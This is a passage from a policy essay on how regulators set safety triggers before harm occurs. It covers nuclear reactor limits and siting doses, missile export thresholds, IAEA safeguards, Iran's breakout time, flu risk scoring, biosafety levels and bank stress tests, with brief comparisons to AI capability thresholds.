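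Lowering the threshold from 100 reported cases to 50 gains only one doubling time, or 3 days. To catch the epidemic at 100 actual cases, officials would have to act at 10 reported ones. Faster reporting can help more, and it doesn't add false alarms. Cutting the lag from 10 days to 4 reduces the ratio of actual to reported cases from 10 to about 2.5, so 100 reported cases would mean about 250 actual ones.

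The multiplier depends on how long the lag is relative to the doubling time. For a disease that doubles every three weeks, the same 10-day lag means about 140 actual cases for every 100 reported, an error officials can tolerate. Bank losses grow more slowly than most epidemics, but the delays are also much longer. In GAO's data, nonperforming loans at the banks that later failed rose from 1.29% of assets in early 2007 to 10.13% in early 2009, doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a supervisor who sees signs of trouble in the loan figures but waits a year for capital to fall will find nearly three times as many bad loans.

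## Reactor limits and the accidents imagined behind them

The scientists behind many reactor limits had no accidents to learn from, so nuclear power is a less clear example of an observed-hazard trigger than it first appears. They started work in 1947, ten years before the first large American nuclear power plant opened, and could draw on little besides physics, radiation medicine and their own imagination.

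### From a pressure reading to a shutdown

Every American power reactor runs under a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that includes operating limits called technical specifications. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* defines the main types. A safety limit protects one of the physical barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant. If a reading exceeds it, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and look for the cause, and may not restart without permission. Automatic devices must be set to correct the problem before a reading reaches the safety limit. A limiting condition for operation sets the minimum equipment or performance the plant needs to run, such as a number of working emergency pumps. An operator who can't meet one must shut down or follow a remedy that the license allows, often a repair within a fixed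 time.

Pressure in a boiling-water reactor shows how these limits fit together. The water that cools the fuel also boils to make steam for the turbine. If the pressure rises, it strains the steel vessel and squeezes the steam bubbles in the core, and with more liquid water between the fuel rods the chain reaction speeds up. The NRC's standard specifications for older General Electric plants give these typical values, in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig):

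| Steam pressure above | Type of limit | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 1,020 psig | Limiting condition for operation | Bring the pressure down within 15 minutes, or shut down within the next 12 hours |
| 1,054 psig | Automatic setting | The protection system shuts the reactor down at once |
| 1,325 psig | Safety limit | Insert all control rods and restore the pressure within two hours; restart only with the NRC's permission |

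Four sensors in two pairs monitor the pressure for the automatic shutdown. When at least one sensor in each pair reads too high, neutron-absorbing control rods enter the core within seconds. One faulty sensor therefore cannot cause a shutdown or prevent one.

Reactor limits resemble a smoke alarm, except that their values come from hypothetical accidents. The plant's owner must derive the limits from a safety analysis of the accidents that the plant has to withstand, known as design-basis accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives the example of an analysis that uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 psig, in which case the license will impose that figure as the safety limit.

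One accident in that analysis begins when valves on all the main steam lines close while the reactor is at full power, so the steam has nowhere to go. Analysts assume that the signal meant to shut the reactor down as soon as the valves move has failed, so the chain reaction continues until a backup signal stops it. They calculate the peak pressure from a starting point of 1,020 psig. The calculation doesn't cover a plant running at a higher pressure, so operators have only 15 minutes to bring the pressure back down.

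The ceiling in the calculation comes instead from the American engineering code for pressure vessels, which allows a brief surge to 110% of a vessel's design pressure. For a vessel designed for 1,250 psig, the limit is 1,375 psig at the bottom, which corresponds to about 1,325 psig in the steam at the top. The code grew out of experience. Boiler accidents in the nineteenth century led many cities and states to pass their own, conflicting laws, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the NRC's official history of early regulation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code in 1915 and had added a section on nuclear vessels by 1963.

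Engineers had seen enough boilers burst to judge when steel is likely to fail, but they had no experience of what a burst reactor vessel would do to a town downwind.

### Trials on paper

In June 1947, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. Teller reasoned that industry had always learned safety by trial and error, which was tolerable when an error killed up to ten people in a car or 150 in an airplane, but a reactor accident could endanger a whole city. He concluded that with reactors, "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic."

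The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to include equipment that would make it impossible. Its members then tried to think of a worse one. If they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they rejected the analysis. By 1951 the AEC required a written report on the hazards of each planned reactor, including the expected damage if its safety equipment failed.

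The first engineer on the committee objected at once, telling Teller that safeguards should come from experience rather than theory, and that nobody could set them for machines so new. The engineer resigned after the first meeting, citing other duties. The committee rejected the engineer's argument for waiting for an observed hazard because waiting might lead to the destruction of a city. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the committee's work was the first attempt to foresee the accidents of a major industry in this way.

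### What physics could supply

The committee's members explained their reasoning at a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences, and they attributed this partly to luck. (A research reactor at Chalk River in Canada had partially melted down in 1952, but nobody died.) Because they expected mistakes sooner or later in any long period of operation, they did not treat the good record as evidence that reactors were safe, and they asked what a reactor contained and how its contents could escape.

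Physicists could already calculate how many radioactive fragments, called fission products, splitting uranium would leave. For a reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat, small by later standards, the radioactivity one day after shutdown would equal that of 300 tons of radium. A year's worth of fission products could contaminate a layer of air one kilometer deep and 1,000 kilometers on a side up to the limit then considered tolerable. Studies of radium, X-rays and the atomic bombings had already shown what such doses do to people. The three physicists and chemists judged radioactive poisons so much more toxic than chemical ones that they posed a new kind of problem.

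Fission products also continue to give off heat after the chain reaction stops. McCullough and colleagues gave a formula that other physicists had established by experiment:

*P*(*t*) = 0.07 × *P*₀ × *t*^(−0.2),

where *P*₀ is the reactor's normal power and *t* is the time since shutdown in seconds. Ten seconds after shutdown, the 250,000-kilowatt reactor would still produce about 11,000 kilowatts. After a day it would produce about 1,800, or 0.7% of normal power, and that is enough to melt the fuel if the cooling fails. The formula meant that shutting a reactor down does not make it safe, and nobody needed an accident to learn this.

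Experiments filled some of the remaining gaps. Researchers in Idaho had deliberately let a small water-cooled reactor run out of control and found that the boiling water usually stopped the chain reaction. In 1954 they pushed the test further and destroyed the reactor with more force than they had predicted.

Other steps in the harm model were guesses. The Geneva paper left open how violently molten uranium would react with water, whether fission products would escape as gas or particles, and whether they would rise high into the air or seep along the ground. Above all, it had no estimate of how often any of this would happen. The size of the loss, *L*, was much easier to defend than its probability, *p*.

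### The accident that designers had to survive

The early government reactors had no containment buildings, so the committee relied on distance. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb for the area around a reactor that the AEC should control. It assumed that half of the fission products would escape in a cloud and that a person at the edge of the area would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose. The radius in miles was

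*R* = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat needed one mile, and one producing a million kilowatts needed ten. A large modern plant would have needed about 17.

Electric companies wanted to build reactors closer to their customers than such distances allowed, to save on transmission lines. The solution was containment, a sealed steel or concrete building around the reactor. But regulators could always imagine an accident that broke the building open. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have put reactors hundreds of miles from any city, while trusting the equipment completely would have allowed them anywhere.

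Their compromise was the maximum credible accident. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria*, a staff draft from about 1960, defines it as the accident with "a credible possibility of occurrence during the lifetime of the reactor" that would release the most dangerous fission products. For water-cooled reactors, the regulators chose the complete rupture of a large pipe. The cooling water would flash into steam, the fuel would melt, and about 16% of the radioactivity, including half of the iodine, would reach the air inside the building. The building would stay intact but leak 0.1% of its air per day.

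That last assumption had the largest effect on the calculated release. The draft assumes that half of the released iodine sticks to surfaces, which leaves a quarter of the reactor's iodine in the air. In the first two hours, a leak of 0.1% per day lets out 0.25 × 0.001 × 2/24, or about two parts in 100,000 of the reactor's iodine. If the building failed at the start and all the airborne iodine escaped, the release would be about 12,000 times larger.

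For a reactor producing a million kilowatts of heat, the draft required an exclusion area of 0.42 miles, compared with ten miles under the old formula, although the draft also assumed a much lower dose at the boundary. The regulators had based the change on a different imagined accident, with no record of actual accidents to justify it.

### Where 25 and 300 rem came from

The siting rule the AEC adopted in 1962 required an exclusion area around the reactor. It had to be large enough that a person at its edge for the first two hours of the imagined accident would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid gland, which absorbs iodine. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological damage. A low-population zone would surround the exclusion area, and the same limits applied to a person at its outer edge for the whole accident. The nearest town of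 more than about 25,000 people had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than that outer edge.

The 25 rem figure came from an existing standard. A national committee on radiation protection had recommended that a radiation worker could receive this dose once in a lifetime, in an emergency, without it counting toward the worker's exposure record. *Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019), an NRC engineer's request to change the limits, quotes a 1959 objection by C. Rogers McCullough, one of the Geneva authors and by then a veteran of the AEC's advisory committee. The standard was meant for someone who knowingly accepts a roughly predictable dose to save a life or valuable property. McCullough thought it made no sense as a limit for the public in a reactor accident, "since one cannot predict the accident."

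The thyroid figure of 300 rem had less support. J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory pointed out that radiation standards allowed the thyroid about six times the whole-body dose, which would give 150 rem. The AEC's director of biology and medicine told the advisers that there was no generally accepted figure for iodine, and Mazuzan and Walker call the 300 rem figure "completely arbitrary." AEC staff also knew that an exposure giving an adult 300 rem might give a small child two or three times as much.

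The final rule added a footnote saying that neither figure was an acceptable emergency dose for the public. They were reference values that regulators could use to compare sites, much as a bank regulator can compare banks using a ratio that doesn't predict failure exactly. A designer could reduce the calculated dose with a tighter building or a larger site, and a regulator could check the arithmetic.

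The resulting distances also agreed with decisions the AEC had already made. For the Dresden plant in Illinois, the calculated exclusion distance was 0.5 miles, the same as the actual distance. Indian Point, near New York City, had 0.3 miles instead of the calculated 0.48, but the regulators accepted its double containment as compensation. The agreement is weak evidence that the distances were safe, because the staff had set out to put existing practice into writing.

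The regulators accepted that they might be wrong about the worst accident. An AEC official told Congress in 1961 that substantially larger accidents were theoretically possible, and that the distance to the nearest town should prevent deaths there even if the containment broke. The advisory committee was similarly cautious about novel designs. In *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors*, a December 1960 paper, it wanted these reactors to be more isolated the more uncertain their safety was.

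### What counts as credible

Early critics noticed that the word "credible" had no numerical definition. *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961), the AEC's collection of responses to its proposal, includes one from a legal research project at the University of Michigan. The project's members could not see how anyone would identify a "maximum believable accident" as precisely as the rule seemed to require. They suggested that applicants list every type of accident credible for their reactor, and that the AEC not base its decision on the worst one alone. They thought that less serious and more likely accidents mattered more, at least for test reactors.

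Whether an accident counts as "incredible" can depend on how many reactors are considered. If an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year at a given reactor, the chance at that reactor over 40 years is about 0.4%, and its owner might reasonably call the accident incredible. In a country with 100 such reactors, the chance that it happens at least once in those 40 years is about 33%.

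Japan's nuclear industry association argued that the AEC had not described a maximum credible accident, because such an accident would differ between designs and the AEC had assumed the same hypothetical release for every reactor. The association preferred to judge each case separately until there was more experience, and feared that the public would treat provisional figures as permanent. Oak Ridge objected to one of the AEC's stated objectives, that even an accident worse than the maximum credible one should not kill a "catastrophic" number of people. It argued that designers could hardly meet that goal if nobody specified the accident or the number.

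The AEC's own safety advisers opposed fixed numbers too. In October 1960 they warned that official figures could discourage the search for better ones and make plant owners less alert to dangers the rule had missed. Clifford Beck, who led the staff work, replied that the alternative was to judge each case without defined criteria. A 1958 case supports Beck. The company behind a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, calculated that the reactor's worst accident could give a person at the boundary a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem, 16 times the later limit. The advisers were uneasy, but they had no agreed limit to apply, so they approved the site subject to conditions on the containment and the surrounding land.

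The two sides compromised by calling the numbers a guide. The AEC described the whole rule as interim until experience allowed a better one, but the 25 rem figure is still in use.

### Who did the anticipating

The people who imagined these accidents worked for the AEC or advised it, and the AEC was also responsible for making nuclear power succeed. A 1954 law opened the industry to private companies and required the agency both to promote it and to protect the public. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, government leaders at the time worried more about falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union than about the need for electricity.

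Many of the advisers had ties to industry. In 1955 the committee included employees of Monsanto, Phillips Petroleum and other chemical companies, along with university scientists, an insurance expert and a Weather Bureau meteorologist. McCullough, its chairman, was on leave from Monsanto and was also a senior official in the AEC division that licensed reactors. When the AEC revised its siting proposal in 1961, it copied whole sections from a draft by the industry's trade association. This industry involvement is the closest older parallel to AI companies writing thresholds for their own models.

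The advisers still raised objections under this arrangement, and Teller's friends called the first group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention." But the AEC decided how much their advice would count. It did not consult the early committee on how to weigh safety against its other aims, and in 1956 it approved a fast breeder reactor near Detroit although the advisers had said there was too little information to be sure it would be safe. The approval angered members of Congress, who in 1957 required the AEC to get a report from the committee on every power reactor and publish it. In 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the coolant in the Detroit reactor and some of the fuel melted, but no one was harmed. Congress eventually split the AEC in two, and the NRC took over regulation in 1975.

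Between 1945 and 1962, the AEC's operations had 22 accidental chain reactions, which killed six people, three of them at a small army reactor in Idaho in 1961. All six were workers, so this short record provided almost no evidence about the danger to a city.

### From one accident to thousands

Regulators did not estimate the probability of the maximum credible accident. As early as 1958, an AEC adviser remarked that the committee always assumed such an accident would happen and had never analyzed how likely it was. In 1967, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed that the largest release a regulator would tolerate should depend on its probability.

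Engineers could already estimate such probabilities with fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. An overlooked connection can therefore matter more than the reliability of the pumps. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that engineers knew their totals could be badly wrong and used fault trees only to compare designs.

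In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of a major accident. According to Nuclear News (2021), he planned to calculate the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures and add them up. The final version of the resulting Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was published in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and found that small leaks, equipment breakdowns and human error contributed more to that risk than the large pipe rupture that had dominated earlier thinking.

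This changed the harm model by letting engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown, which had never happened at a commercial plant of this type, from records of broken pumps and stuck valves in power plants and other industries. The meltdown record alone could not have supported the result. American plants of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by the rule of 3/*n* shows only that the risk was below about 1.5% per year. Confirming a figure of 1 in 20,000 would take some 60,000 reactor-years without one.

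But the total covers only the chains that analysts think of, and it depends on their guesses about shared causes and human mistakes. In 1978, reviewers for the NRC, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on March 28, 1979, the main water supply to the steam generators failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the automatic trigger shut the reactor down within about eight seconds, as intended. Then the valve stuck open and cooling water poured out. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. A gauge led them to think the system had too much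 water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Decay heat, which the 1955 formula describes, melted about half of the core.

The Three Mile Island accident was the less dramatic kind that WASH-1400 had emphasized, a small leak made worse by human error. But the study had examined two plants of other designs, and the relief valve opened more often in Three Mile Island's type of reactor than in those. The study's probability estimate also looks too low, although one accident can't establish the true rate. American plants had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, and at the estimated 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%.

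The older harm model was wrong about the cause of the accident but did not underestimate the consequences. It was based on a core melting inside a building that stayed intact, and the building did stay intact. The NRC estimated that a person at the plant's boundary would have received less than 0.1 rem, compared with the 25 rem in the siting rule.

There had also been a warning from experience. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power, and they found the leak in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send plants new instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received them.

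After the accident, the NRC required plants to install instruments that show the actual position of relief valves, and it gradually used probabilistic methods more. Since 1995 the Code of Federal Regulations has listed four grounds for imposing a limiting condition for operation. Two refer to design-basis accidents, and a third covers instruments that detect damage to the cooling system. The fourth applies to any equipment that "operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment" has shown to be important to public safety.

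## Rules that act on what something could do before it does harm

Governments wrote rules based on capabilities decades before AI companies did. Exporting countries restrict rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead, and inspectors track plutonium that a government could make into a bomb. These rules are the strongest evidence against the idea that most safety triggers respond to observed hazards.

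However, a capability trigger, whose indicator is an ability or potential, need not be anticipatory. A legal limit on alcohol in a driver's blood applies before the driver hits anyone, but lawmakers based it on a long record of crashes. Three questions help separate the two ideas: whether the indicator describes an ability or potential, whether that kind of harm had already occurred when officials wrote the rule, and whether the harm model came from experience, established science or conjecture.

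### The missile limits of 1987

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among 35 countries to restrict exports of missiles and the equipment for making them. Its main indicator is whether a rocket or drone can carry at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometers. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of any system that can, whatever the buyer wants it for, and they may not export factories for such systems at all. The MTCR is not a treaty, so each government applies the rules through its own laws, and nobody verifies that it does.

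The two numbers come from an imagined attack. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained that 500 kilograms is the mass of a fairly crude nuclear weapon, and 300 kilometers is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where the negotiators thought a nuclear war likely (quoted in Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*). Governments also considered the range a workable figure on which they could agree.

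None of the events that prompted the Missile Technology Control Regime had hurt anyone. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists four that alarmed the United States: South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India tested a satellite launcher in 1980, and a West German company tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. American officials began working on an agreement in late 1982, and the Group of Seven industrialized countries released the guidelines in April 1987. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier, 1995) gives a first-hand account of the negotiations.

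These experts knew the harm that ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons had each done, and they anticipated what the two could do together. Armies had fired ballistic missiles in the Second World War and in the war between Iran and Iraq, both of which *Iraqi Ballistic Missile Program* (Jones, 1992) reviews. The attacks continued after 1987, and Iraqi missiles killed about 2,000 Iranians during seven weeks in early 1988, according to NTI's *Iraq Missile Overview*. The atomic bombings of 1945 had shown what a nuclear weapon does to a city. But nobody had ever attacked an enemy with a nuclear-armed missile, and nobody has since. The regime exempts crewed aircraft, the only means anyone has used to deliver a nuclear weapon in war.

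MTCR members later widened the rule because of what inspectors found in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for its missiles. Such warheads can weigh much less than 500 kilograms, so a missile below the original threshold could still deliver them. In 1992 and 1993 members extended the presumption of denial to any missile if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They also began to require export licenses for every system with a range of 300 kilometers, whatever its payload. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments therefore now consider what the buyer intends as well as what the missile can do.

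A rule based only on what a technology could do also restricts many harmless uses. Satellite launchers and ballistic missiles use virtually identical technology, which the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) controls, so a country with a peaceful space program faces the same presumption of denial as one that wants a weapon. India long criticized the regime as discriminatory and an obstacle to development before joining it in 2016.

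Large drones have caused the same problem for the exporters, whose lost sales were easier to see than any harm from the drones. In 2020 the United States decided to treat some drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometers per hour as less sensitive, although they exceed the range and payload limits. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an American official told Reuters the United States would otherwise cede the market to Turkey and China. Some experts have warned for at least 25 years that buyers could convert drones into cruise missiles. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), it is unclear whether any country is trying to, and two RAND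 studies played down the risk.

It is hard to tell how much harm the limits have prevented. Spector says diplomacy based on them helped end a joint missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, two Brazilian programs, and a South African one. Outside events, such as new governments or the collapse of the Soviet Union, also contributed to nearly all of these successes. Iran and North Korea, which never joined, kept improving their missiles.

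### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. To judge how much missing material would matter, it uses the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the material would need more processing.

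An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s traces the underlying estimates to a 1967 United Nations report on nuclear weapons. The agency presented its detection goals to its governing board in a report for 1977. It called the values provisional and acknowledged that they depended on policy as well as physics, but they are still in use.

The threshold mainly determines how thorough inspections are. Inspectors aim to discover the loss of one significant quantity before a government could turn it into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to check separated plutonium far more often than fresh reactor fuel.

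If the agency concludes that a government has diverted material, its director general must promptly tell the board. The board must report any violation to the UN Security Council and can cut off assistance. Like the International Health Regulations, the rule fixes the response up to the report but leaves open what happens afterwards, which depends on politics. The IAEA observed in the booklet that governments were very reluctant to specify in advance what sanctions they would impose.

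When inspectors analyze how a country could obtain bomb material, they consider only what is technically plausible and don't judge the government's intentions. The older inspection rules assumed that a country might have the equipment to convert the material, even if nobody had seen that equipment.

The harm model has two parts, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other. Physicists and weapons designers knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and everyone knew what a bomb could do. But there was no recorded case of what the inspectors were guarding against, a secret diversion from an inspected plant. The IAEA reported in the booklet that it had found none in twenty years. As with the reactors, the lack of cases proved little, since the inspections themselves may have deterred governments from trying.

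Even the part with good science behind it is disputed. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has argued for cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. That would mean about 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 kilograms of uranium-235.

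The 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium partly reflects what member governments are willing to pay for. Moore estimates that halving it would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency that carries them out is chronically short of money. In the expected-loss rule, a lower threshold would raise *C*, but nobody can say how much it would reduce *p*.

### A year from a bomb

A country can stay below every limit on missing nuclear material and still prepare to make a bomb quickly. This underlying capacity is called *nuclear latency*. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes it as a spectrum of technologies and skills, with a uranium mine and a research reactor near one end and large enrichment plants, explosives expertise and suitable missiles near the other.

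Breakout time, which measures one part of that spectrum, is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Analysts calculate it from the country's enrichment capacity and the size and enrichment level of its uranium stockpile. A country has a shorter breakout time if it has more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, or if its stockpile is already partly enriched.

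The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran wanted to keep the country's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at one year or more for at least ten years. To do this, they limited Iran's centrifuges and capped its stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium compound enriched to 3.67%. A State Department official later called breakout time "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Inspectors checked the stockpile and the centrifuges, which they could count, so breakout time was not itself a trigger.

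By then, not only the bomb but also the danger had a precedent, since North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the agreed limits in July 2019. American officials put the breakout time at as little as one week by March 2022, and "probably less than one week" by May 2025. These estimates assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had thought it more likely to use a secret one. They also covered only the time needed to produce the uranium. Making a working weapon from it would have taken several more months, or about a year by some estimates.

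An ability can also exist for years without anyone using it. More than three years after officials first gave the one-week figure, US intelligence still publicly assessed that Iran was not building a weapon. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites anyway. No agreed rule tied the strikes to any breakout time. The IAEA then withdrew its inspectors, so outsiders now know less about the indicator than before.

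### Influenza viruses in animals

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has used its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool since 2011. Agency scientists and outside experts developed it to compare influenza viruses that circulate in animals and do not yet spread easily among people. The CDC can therefore assess a virus's risk earlier than it could by counting human cases.

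Specialists score each virus from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, which cover the properties of the virus itself, people's immunity, the severity of the illness, how widely the virus circulates in animals, and how often it infects humans. The CDC then combines the scores into two ratings, one for how likely the virus is to become able to spread among people and one for how much harm it would do if it did. Human infections count most toward the first rating, and severity counts most toward the second. A 2017 strain of H7N9 bird flu scored 6.5 for likelihood and 7.5 for impact, among the highest scores the agency has given.

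Officials use the tool's scores to decide which viruses deserve a trial vaccine or closer study, but no score triggers a required response. The tool is therefore more an aid to judgement than a trigger regime.

The CDC scores animal flu viruses for a kind of harm that has happened before. The 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people, and influenza caused further pandemics in 1957, 1968 and 2009. These four events show that animal viruses can cause pandemics and that severity varies enormously, but they are too few to show which virus will be next. Before 2009, many experts were most worried about bird flu in Asia, but the pandemic virus came from pigs in North America. The CDC therefore presents the scores as a way to set priorities, not as predictions.

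### Containment by an agent's properties

The CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set out four biosafety levels in a 1984 manual for laboratories. Anthropic later based its AI Safety Levels on them. The biosafety level depends on a microbe's properties, such as how it spreads, how severe its disease is and whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and on the work that scientists plan to do with it. Level 1 covers microbes that do not usually make healthy adults ill. Level 4 covers dangerous microbes that may spread through the air and often have no treatment. Each level has its own requirements for training, equipment and building design.

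This is almost purely a capability trigger, since the laboratory must have the containment before anyone opens a vial. But the people who wrote it had decades of accidents to learn from. Robert Pike, a microbiologist, had compiled records of 4,079 laboratory infections that occurred between 1930 and 1978, 168 of them fatal. In 1967, laboratory workers in West Germany and Yugoslavia caught a previously unknown disease from imported monkeys. It infected 31 people and killed seven, and scientists named the virus Marburg after one of the cities where the outbreak occurred.

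Pike's count could show which microbes infected laboratory workers and how often the infections killed them. It couldn't show the probability of an accident in a year's work, because nobody knew how many people had worked with each microbe or for how long. Experts had to judge that probability. They also wrote a rule that an unfamiliar microbe closely resembling a Level 4 agent stays at Level 4 until there is enough evidence to move it down. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that something is safe, as AI companies have done when their tests were inconclusive.

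### Imagined recessions

Bank stress tests try to remedy the delay in capital ratios. Supervisors estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical severe recession, rather than how much it has now. The Federal Reserve and other regulators first did this on a large scale in early 2009, with the 19 largest American banking companies. They projected that a deeper recession would cost these companies about $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in additional capital. Congress made regular tests compulsory in 2010.

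A 2020 Federal Reserve rule turned the results into a trigger. Suppose a large bank's common equity ratio is 12%, and the test projects that it would fall to 8.5% at the worst point. The bank also plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets over the following year. Its extra buffer is then 3.5% plus 0.5%, or 4%, on top of the 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank. If its actual ratio drops below 8.5%, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. (The buffer is never less than 2.5%, and the very largest banks need more.)

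The recession in a bank stress test is hypothetical, but real recessions have ruined banks many times. Supervisors estimate losses from statistical relationships between past loan defaults and figures such as unemployment and house prices. The indicator measures a bank's potential losses rather than an ability to do harm.

Even a stress test with a long record can fail if it uses the wrong scenario. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term interest rates near zero, but the Fed raised them by more than four percentage points that year, which led to the bond losses at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank was not yet subject to the test, and this scenario would not have exposed the problem if it had been. An earlier stress test, which a 1992 law required for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also failed. Their regulator still rated them adequately capitalized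 in mid-2008, two months before the government had to take control of them.

### Answers to the three questions

| Rule and year | Authors | Ability or potential? | Harm already on record | Source of the harm model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile limits, 1987 | Government experts from seven countries | Yes: range and payload | Missile attacks and atomic bombings, but no nuclear missile attack | Experience and engineering, extended to a new combination |
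| Significant quantity, 1977 | IAEA, using a 1967 UN report | Yes: what the material could become | Atomic bombings, but no known diversion from an inspected plant | Established science; conjecture about the path |
| One-year breakout target, 2015 | Government negotiators | Yes: speed of producing bomb material | Atomic bombings; North Korea's path to a bomb | Established science; conjecture about secret plants |
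| Influenza tool, 2011 | CDC and outside experts | Yes: spread among people | Four pandemics since 1918 | Experience, with expert judgement |
| Biosafety levels, 1984 | CDC and NIH | Yes: infection and severity | Thousands of laboratory infections | Experience, with analogy for new microbes |
| Bank stress tests, 2009 | Federal Reserve and other regulators | Potential loss, not an ability | Bank failures in many recessions | Experience, through statistical models |

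For decades, governments have acted on what something could do, so the simplest version of the claim is false. Every row of the table fits a narrower hypothesis, that regulators use capability triggers mostly for kinds of harm that people have already suffered. However, the table covers well-known rules and is not a representative sample.

The hypothesis also depends on how broadly one defines a kind of harm. The missile limits followed a demonstrated harm if the kind is "a nuclear explosion in a city", but not if it is "a nuclear missile attack". Testing instead whether anyone could estimate *p* by counting past cases gives a less clear-cut result. Supervisors can roughly do this for bank losses. There have been too few influenza pandemics for a good estimate, laboratories lacked the total needed to calculate a rate, and there were no past cases of nuclear missile attacks or secret diversions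 to count.

The people who wrote these rules all had evidence of *L*, the size of the loss. In 1987, people didn't need a model to know that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. They disagreed about who might get a missile and whether whoever got one would use it. The AI thresholds for biological weapons are closer to the missile limits in this respect than they first appear, since past epidemics show how large the loss could be. There is no comparable loss on record for AI that automates research or that people lose control of.

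### Restrictions without a precedent

A few restrictions came before any harm of the kind they were meant to prevent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had stationed one there, and a treaty of the early 1970s did the same for the seabed. Both treaties are partial exceptions, because the weapons were familiar and only the location was new. They are also flat bans with no threshold to measure. The IAEA's booklet notes that, apart from the one in Latin America, nuclear-weapon-free zones had got beyond the proposal stage only where "no major strategic or military interests were yet at stake." The reactor siting rules are another partial exception, since regulators planned for accidents that had never happened but knew a great deal about radiation.

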